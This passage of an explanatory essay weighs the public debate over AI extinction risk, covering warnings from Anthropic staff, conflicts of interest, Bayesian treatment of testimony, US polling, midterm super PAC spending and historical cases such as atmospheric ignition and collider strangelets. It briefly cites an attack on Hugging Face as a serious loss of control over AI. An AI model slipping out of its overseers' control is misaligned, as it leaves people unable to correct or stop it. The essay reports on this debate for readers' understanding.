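Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, supported them in a personal capacity and wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He declined to give a probability because he thinks the risk depends on what companies and governments choose to do. A year earlier, he had told Axios there was a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

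All this is good evidence that many people at Anthropic are afraid, but weaker evidence about "the people building AI" in general. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reports that Arun Rao, who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks such views are common at Anthropic, less common at OpenAI and unusual at Google DeepMind and Meta. Coxon himself wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake.

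### Suspicion of both sides

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three motives that people who distrust the warnings suspect companies of having. Companies might want customers to think that a product able to kill everyone must also be good at office work. They might want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism. Or they might want regulatory capture, in which the government decides that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI and shuts out everyone else.

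The investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and their allies make the third accusation. Africanews reports that they call the worriers a front for companies that want to crush their rivals. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that small firms could not afford to comply with safety rules.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball gives another reason for distrusting the industry. He thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists therefore accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's authority without asking what it was based on. Ball suspects that the companies now believe the myth themselves, so his criticism doesn't depend on anybody lying.

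People can also have a financial interest in offering reassurance. Andreessen's firm invests in AI. Jensen Huang, who wants AI development to go faster, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI runs on. A long pause could cost both of them a great deal. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, the only unworried one of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied 31 texts about AI by prominent commentators, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people who predict catastrophe. They conclude that the economic assumptions in this literature support particular political interests. They chose the texts by hand, so the study can illustrate the pattern but can't measure how common it is.

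Critics of AI regulation often invoke "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 name for a kind of political alliance. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

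"Bootleggers and Baptists" explains how a rule can attract enough support to pass. It doesn't address whether alcohol is harmful, and the Baptists may be right that it is. But it gives a reason to read the details of a proposal, because the two groups want different rules. A bootlegger wants liquor shops closed on Sundays but doesn't want the police to arrest bootleggers. Similarly, a company that wants to capture its regulator should prefer a licence that it can obtain and a start-up can't, and should oppose a ban on its own next model.

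Anthropic's proposal is harder to classify. In its first statement about Coxon, the company called for a legal and verifiable way for AI companies to jointly set the pace of new releases. This would restrain Anthropic too. But competitors who agree to slow down can also save money and protect their lead, which is one reason competition law restricts such agreements. Whether the proposal looks more like a safety measure or a cartel depends on who would be bound by it and who would verify compliance.

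Opponents of regulation have Baptists and bootleggers too. Some sincerely believe that faster progress will save lives or that the state should leave software alone, and they are allied with investors who would profit from having no rules. (Both camps also spend heavily on elections.)

Some alliances don't fit either description. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nobel and Turing Award winners signed a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic unsafe. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and a well-known accelerationist who calls himself Beff Jezos also signed it. No single motive would explain why all of them signed.

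### How much an interest should count

A roofer who says that a roof leaks will earn money by repairing it, but the roof may still leak. The roofer's interest is irrelevant if water is dripping on the floor, and matters only when the homeowner has to rely on the roofer's word.

Probability theory shows how much a speaker's interest should matter. Suppose an AI researcher would warn the public with a probability of 0.5 if the danger were real, meaning that AI built with present methods will kill everyone unless developers change course. If the danger were not real but she stood to gain from warning, she would still warn with a probability of 0.25. Her warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so it should double a listener's odds that it is. If she stood to lose by warning, she might warn with a probability of only 0.05 when there was no danger. Her warning would then be ten times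 as likely if the danger were real, and should multiply the odds by ten.

A listener who starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, or about 18 percent, and multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53 percent. The table adds two invented examples of reassurance.

| Statement | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Odds of danger multiplied by | A listener at 10% moves to |
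|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that pays | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 18% |
| Warning that is costly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| Reassurance that pays | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 7.7% |
| Reassurance that is costly | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1% |

An investor's reassurance about AI is weak evidence because the investor would probably have given it even if the danger were real. A safety researcher who said the danger was imaginary, and lost her job as a result, would deserve much more attention.

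Coxon's warning appears to have cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though Axios gives no figure. Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, whose value would rise if fear helped sell AI and fall if fear led to strict regulation.

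However, Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by quitting, and he decided to quit before he decided to make a public statement about it. By then, he risked little by posting the warning except the goodwill of future employers. Resigning was the larger sacrifice, and it suggests that he believed what he later wrote.

Coxon also wanted an audience, so he drafted the posts with a friend and asked other friends to help spread them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal in advance. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination but still thinks Coxon was sincere. Seeking publicity is very weak evidence of insincerity, because a sincere person who thought everyone might die would seek it too.

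Hubinger still works at Anthropic and probably owns shares in it. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products seems unlikely to help sell shares, and The Information thought his post might complicate the sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The price does not show whether the warnings helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

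The prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue if a company omits one. Lawyers might therefore include the warning even if they thought the probability was tiny, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The blogger Reece (2026) responded to it with "Yawn" and put the risk to humanity at zero.

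Some facts about a witness don't change the odds that AI is dangerous. Protos's article emphasizes that Hubinger worked for the cryptocurrency company Ripple as a student, but he would have had that job whether or not AI is dangerous.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Alexander has good evidence that the worried executives did not invent their fears to sell shares. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the dangers of superintelligence. Hubinger gave a similar warning in 2022, when he worked for a little-known nonprofit, according to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek article based on Washington Post reporting.

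A belief can be both sincere and convenient. Coxon writes that people at Anthropic think they have to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. Someone could have held that view for years before it made them rich, and the money would still make it harder to give up.

Sincere people can also mislead each other. Suppose researchers must give up so much money to issue a warning that only those convinced of the danger do it, and half of those who are convinced speak up. If the danger is real, 80 percent of researchers become convinced. If it is not, 40 percent still become convinced because their colleagues are. The probability of a warning from any one researcher is then 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. A warning therefore only doubles the odds that the danger is real, however much money the researcher gave up, because the sacrifice rules out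 lying but not a shared mistake.

Lambert thinks something like this has happened. He writes that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment of technical progress. Lambert has a stake too. He says openly that he supports open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that he worries governments will restrict them. Readers should discount his reassurance a little for the same reason they discount the warnings.

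Agreement among witnesses is also weaker evidence when they may share the same mistakes. Ten independent witnesses who each double the odds of a claim together multiply them by 1,024, but ten who are all repeating what one person told them only double the odds. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company, and when Coxon told Wired that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", he said he was quoting his colleagues. The agreement of these three is therefore worth much less than three separate investigations. Andreessen, Sacks and their allies have similar investments and move in the same circles, so a dozen of them do not count as a dozen independent witnesses either.

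### Who becomes an expert

Even experts who never speak to each other can agree for a bad reason, because people choose their jobs partly based on what they already believe.

Suppose 1,000 computer science students take the same course, and afterward 200 of them think AI is very dangerous and 800 do not. Half of the worried students and 5 percent of the unworried ones go into safety research, so 100 of the 140 new safety researchers, or 71 percent, are worried. A quarter of the worried students and half of the unworried ones take jobs building AI, so 50 of the 450 new builders, or 11 percent, are worried. A journalist who interviewed both groups would find sharp disagreement between experts, though none of them had learned anything about the danger since the course.

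Anthropic's staff have probably gone through two such filters. People who don't fear AI have less reason to prefer a company known for safety, and people who fear it too much to build it refuse to join or, like Coxon, leave. Those who remain tend to think that AI is very dangerous and that their own company should build it anyway.

Marks observes that senior employees are more worried, perhaps because they know more. But people from the AI safety movement founded the company, and the earliest employees have had the most time to become senior, so the same pattern would appear even if they had learned nothing frightening since they joined.

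The researchers who now lead the field got there by betting early on rapid progress in AI, when most of their colleagues doubted it, and being right. They may understand the technology better than others do. They may also be people who always expect rapid progress and will keep expecting it after it slows down.

One way to reduce the problem is to look for people who changed their minds after choosing a career. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing AI before they began to warn about it, so fear can't explain why they entered the field. A safety researcher who became convinced that the danger was small would be equally useful evidence for the other side. But people who change their minds get more attention than people who reconsider and keep their old view, and nobody has counted how many have changed their minds in each direction.

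### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested comparing their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. For AI extinction risk, each of these tests either fails or helps only partly.

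A layperson usually can't check a technical argument but can see whether an expert has an answer to the other side's objections. Lambert argues that AI will improve itself less dramatically than many researchers expect, because it is superhuman at some tasks and still poor at others, and because people remain a bottleneck in building models. One reader replied point by point. For example, Lambert had written that nobody has proved self-improvement would cause the predicted disasters, and the reader answered that the Hugging Face attack had shown a serious loss of control without it. By the end, the reader suspected they simply disagreed about how fast AI would advance. A layperson can follow this exchange and see where the two disagree, but still can't tell who is right.

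Counting how many experts agree can mislead, because they may rely on the same sources and because the ones who speak publicly choose to do so. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence. Surveys are better than counting posts on X, because the researchers who answer don't have to seek publicity. Alexander cites AI Impacts' latest survey, in which about half of the researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, to show that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. The survey shows that many people with no shares to sell are worried, which refutes the idea that the companies made the fear up. But it probably included too few researchers from the leading companies to show that the two groups are equally worried.

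Credentials help exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about the risk. It is also unclear which credentials are relevant. Coxon knows how to make AI models more capable, which is a different skill from predicting whether a civilisation would lose control of them. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news about AI. Her objection is fair, but it also applies to the people who offer reassurance, because nobody has studied a superintelligence.

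Considering experts' interests is most useful when only one of them has any. In this debate, the heads of AI companies and the investors who oppose them both have fortunes at stake. Their interests are still a reason to pay more attention to university researchers than to either group, but deciding who is independent takes care. Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which has been true only since he left Google in 2023. He also lists Paul Christiano among the people who left OpenAI and then warned about AI, but Christiano had joined OpenAI's board by the time Alexander's essay appeared.

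Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't judge the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether it happens. When Amodei predicted that AI would take over the work of software engineers, Lambert didn't take him seriously, but an AI now writes all of Lambert's code. Lambert credits the safety community with remarkable foresight about the technology, but says that being right about recent trends doesn't make its more speculative predictions true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views of the long-term risks, which supports his caution.

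Future events won't help much either. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He said "could", so an uneventful 2027 would count against him only slightly. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent allows for a nearly 90 percent chance that humanity survives the decade, so its survival would not prove him wrong.

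## Parties, voters and the question of who may decide

In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction from AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, in which one-third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The share was 40 percent among Democrats, 34 percent among independents and 24 percent among Republicans.

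In a September survey for Politico, 72 percent of people on the left and 61 percent on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Some journalists still see hardly any gap between the two sides. *Poll* (2026), a report on the survey by the conservative outlet The Blaze, stresses that 17 percent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A further 26 percent of the left and 17 percent of the right saw a significant risk, and 29 and 27 percent saw a moderate one.

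Republicans used to be more anxious than Democrats about AI in everyday life, a milder worry than extinction. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report Pew Research Center surveys that asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. Among Democrats, the share who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025.

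### Why one poll finds 73 percent and another 33

Two weeks before the ABC poll came out, Quinnipiac University reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The table lists this result alongside others.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
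| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |

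Much of the difference between the 2026 polls' headline figures comes from which answers they count. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 73 percent combines 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63 percent includes 26 percent who called the risk moderate. Without these milder answers, the figures for the three polls are 38, 37 and 33 percent.

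That agreement is partly luck, because the questions are about different things, and none of them measures the public's p(doom). People can be very concerned about something they think unlikely, as many parents are about kidnapping. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten human survival" also covers a danger that humanity overcomes. ABC asked about the size of the risk but let people decide what "high" means, and some would call a 2 percent risk of human extinction high.

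Survey questions that add a deadline make human extinction from AI sound less likely. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, polled 2,444 American adults to try to reproduce an alarming result from YouGov. YouGov had asked more than 20,000 people how concerned they were, if at all, about AI ending the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction was within a set period and got much lower figures. When it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only about 4 percent chose AI.

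People also use the word "likely" loosely. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, 70 percent said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62 percent said the same of an act of God, 44 percent of AI, and 25 percent of an alien invasion. Because majorities called more than one cause likely, these answers are hard to read as serious forecasts.

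### Whether party leaders caused the divide

President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Voters may have followed the politicians they trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. The YouGov trend doesn't fit the simplest version of this theory, because conservatives did not become less worried. But they might have become more worried, as liberals did, if Trump had taken the warnings seriously.

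An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would show all participants the same extinction warning, telling some that it came from Trump, others that it came from Sanders, and the rest nothing about its source. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, though several studies resemble parts of it.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed political statements about AI and automation to people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The 11,418 participants included a control group that read no statement. The statements were about jobs and the economy, and the researchers presented them as fictitious so that nobody would connect them with a real leader. A pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each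 statement had more effect on people who started with the opposite outlook, so opinions moved closer together. This suggests that arguments about AI don't divide people by themselves, but the study didn't test what happens when a party leader makes them. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also had American voters rate real quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed. Voters liked statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley much better. The survey had no second group that saw the names, so it doesn't show how much the speaker matters.

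*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* describes experiments in which accurate information made people think vaccines were less harmful only when it came from a source in their own party. Voters could react to warnings about AI in the same way. But the cases differ, because most people had decades of experience with vaccines before the parties divided over them, and nobody has experience with superintelligence.

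In polls, the gap between the parties grows when a question brings in the government or its leaders. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters described in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build advanced AI until they can control it. In the ABC poll, 80 percent of Democrats but 54 percent of Republicans said that the federal government, which Trump leads, was doing too little to regulate AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey. A question about Trump and Harris will divide the parties whatever its subject, so the gap is weak evidence of disagreement about AI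 itself.

The process is easier to follow among politicians. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators' offices and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois from 2019 to 2022. Legislators from both parties often cooperated at first, because neither party had a settled position. Supporters could present a bill as a matter of insurance or criminal justice, whichever would cause less of a fight. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on. If the same happens with extinction risk, the party that usually favours regulation will come to believe in the danger and the other will doubt it, whatever the evidence.

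The parties do not yet have unified positions on AI. In November 2025, Tech Brew (2025) described a growing split among Republican politicians between populists and Silicon Valley's allies. Republican voters were also split in the ABC poll, where 80 percent of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans.

### What the midterm elections can show

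Two groups backed by people in the AI industry spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Both work through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. (It is not the London polling firm Public First, which worked for Politico.) *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections.

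NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (59 percent). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85 percent). Its higher success rate doesn't mean that voters preferred light regulation, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Some of them don't share its views. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state regulation.

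The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Sledge, working from federal records before the general election, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost despite having almost twice as much money on his side, so it is hard to argue that the industry simply bought the seat. But the voters were choosing a member of Congress rather than voting on AI policy, and a Bores supporter might have cared mainly about housing.

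After the primary, the industry became more cautious. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future when OpenAI's employees protested. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A campaign finance expert he interviewed thought the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers.

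Voters had many reasons to dislike AI besides extinction risk. In the ABC poll, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction, and 72 percent opposed a new data center in their community. On election day, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Someone who votes against a data center because of her electricity bill has not expressed an opinion on extinction risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls the fear of extinction and opposition to data centers "two distinct channels of opposition".

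Fear of extinction doesn't seem to decide many votes. In a June 2026 poll by the magazine The Argument, about a quarter of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely put other issues first. Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap between intention and action. Almost 43 percent of their participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3 percent signed one.

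### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics who focus on AI's present harms think talk of extinction draws attention away from them. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Attention is limited, so a senator who spends an afternoon hearing about superintelligence can't spend it on a faulty algorithm that denied people welfare payments. Companies may prefer the hearing on superintelligence, because rules against a future danger cost them nothing now.

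Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or praised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about both kinds of risk. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, contrary to what the critics' claim about the public implies. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

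The experiments are good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction replaces people's other fears. But a survey respondent can tick "very concerned" for every item on the list, and the critics' argument is about limited resources, such as hearing dates, grants and front pages, which the experiments did not measure. The experiments also tested reactions to only a few headlines, whereas the critics object to years of coverage.

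Whether concern about extinction leads a legislature to neglect present harms depends on whether its total attention to AI is fixed. If a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and gives four of them to extinction, present harms lose four. If alarm about extinction leads the committee to hold sixteen hearings, with four still on extinction, present harms get twelve, two more than before. A researcher could count hearings, grants and articles before and after September 2026, when the warnings from Anthropic's staff were widely reported, but would have to account for other events at the time, including the fight over data centers.

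Surveys suggest that worry about AI's present harms and worry about future catastrophe go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) notes that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Campaigners have begun to use this link. The consultancy Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that begins with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moves on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe. It reports that this message worked with conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups are small, and a consultancy has an interest in finding a message that works, but a campaign that wanted people to forget about present harms would need the opposite advice.

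### Who may take the risk, and who may forbid it

At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Sanders complained that the public had "virtually no input" into AI and that a handful of very rich people had made nearly all the decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. His complaint doesn't depend on a high p(doom). A factory owner who exposes a town to a small risk of an explosion normally needs a permit, even if he believes the factory is safe and will benefit everyone.

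Opponents of restrictions make a similar complaint about the state. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to limiting people's freedom because of a disputed forecast. A ban would also harm people who never agreed to it, including patients waiting for new treatments.

Individual consent can't settle when to develop superintelligence, so someone has to decide for everybody. The heart patient in Nick Bostrom's comparison chooses for herself whether to have an operation. Superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at the same time, though the old and ill may want it much sooner than the young and healthy. Whichever date people choose, some will have their lives put at risk against their will or will die for lack of a cure.

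Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked at university centres that study existential risk, but in *Democratising Risk* (2021) they argued that their own field should not be the one to decide what to do about it. They thought the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, mixed the study of extinction with an unusual moral view. On this view, the best future contains enormous numbers of people with very advanced technology, and failing to reach it is a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Few people share that ideal, but anyone who accepts the field's definition of existential risk accepts some of it. Cremer and Kemp also feared that talk of exceptional danger would be used to justify exceptional powers, such as mass surveillance, which could themselves cause a disaster. They wanted researchers to separate the causes of extinction from the question of which futures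 are worth having, recruit people with more varied views, and submit their policy recommendations to democratic judgment.

Their worry about power applies to both extinction and "existential risk", but their moral objection has much more force against "existential risk". People disagree about whether humanity should settle the galaxy, but almost anyone would object to being killed, whatever their philosophy.

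The case for leaving the decision to experts is that most voters know little about AI. Battiston and colleagues gave participants three descriptions of how a chatbot works and offered a reward for picking the correct one. Only 24 percent did, fewer than would be expected from guessing. People whose answers about extinction vary so much with the wording may not have a settled view for a government to follow. With medicines, legislators set a general standard and a regulator's scientists judge whether a new heart drug meets it, and few people would want voters to decide by ballot whether the drug is safe.

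That division of labour works when the scientists roughly agree. Suppose voters decided to accept at most a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent would meet this standard, and the AI experts' median of 3 percent would not. Whoever chose the panel of experts would in effect make the decision, and the public would have no good way to check that choice. I think this is the main weakness of the case for relying on experts on this question, and it would remain even if every expert were honest.

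Americans seem to want experts to decide, but not those who work for AI companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, people's first choices to determine how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. Trust in governments depends on who runs them. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, with Trump in office, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union.

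Citizens' assemblies are one way to combine public judgment with expert knowledge. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, let them question specialists and give them time to deliberate. In November 2023 a panel of 11 members of the British public followed the events around the government's AI safety summit and called for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens, experts and governments. The panel was too small to represent the country, and its subject was AI in general. In a larger American exercise, respondents considered arguments for and against proposed laws. According to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many were convinced by the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic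 AI regulation. No assembly appears to have decided how large a risk of extinction is acceptable.

Even a perfect American assembly would represent only about 4 percent of the people at risk, and Congress would still have to pass its recommendations. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the midterms that any law on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators can therefore block a federal law, which leaves much of the decision to the companies.

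## Atmospheric ignition, particle colliders and nuclear winter compared

Since 1942, physicists have asked whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire, whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and whether smoke from a nuclear war could starve the survivors. These cases are useless as a reference class for estimating the risk from AI, but they help to explain why the AI debate is so difficult. The possibility of extinction does not by itself make a question intractable, since all three cases raised it and only nuclear winter was intractable.

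### Setting the air on fire

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make atoms in the air fuse. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), he feared that each fusion would release heat that would cause more fusions, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Arthur Compton thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than run that risk, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts.

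Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin set out the answer in a secret 1946 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, where physicists had designed the bomb. Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. They therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they didn't know a number, they used the value that made ignition most likely. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed every collision caused a reaction.

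Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They found it disquieting that the margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air that much. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments.

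According to Hackaday, they reached their findings about six months before the first nuclear test, which took place in July 1945. By the time of the 1946 report, bombs had exploded in New Mexico and over Hiroshima and Nagasaki without igniting the atmosphere.

The physicists who did the calculation had a conflict of interest because they also wanted to build the bomb. But they used a theory that their colleagues accepted, and anyone with access could check their work. The public could not argue about the danger because it did not know that the bomb existed. The case is therefore an imperfect test, since the same calculation might have caused a public dispute if it had not been secret.

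### Colliders and the chance of a mistake

Physicists had to make a similar argument in public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). A letter to *Scientific American* raised the possibility of black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that these weren't credible but mentioned another possible danger. Although he called that one "not plausible" too, his comments set off a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

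People feared that colliders could destroy the Earth in three ways. Colliding particles might form a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. They might tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or they might create the other danger Wilczek raised, a strangelet, which is a hypothetical lump of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract atomic nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter.

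Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review these dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found all three "firmly excluded" by well-established physics. Supporters of the collider also had an argument that didn't depend on theories about strangelets. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Moon, some with far more energy than a collider can produce. The supporters reasoned that if such collisions were dangerous, the Moon would no longer exist, as Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains.

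This argument has a gap, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move so fast that it might not react with anything, whereas a head-on collision between two beams could produce a slow one. The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz addressed this in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, newly forming stars would absorb them, and astronomers would see the stars explode. The physicists used the number of explosions astronomers do see to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

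*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) described ways in which such limits could fail but left the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets intact. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument also ignored the fact that only survivors can look back. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

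Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general lesson from this episode. When a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

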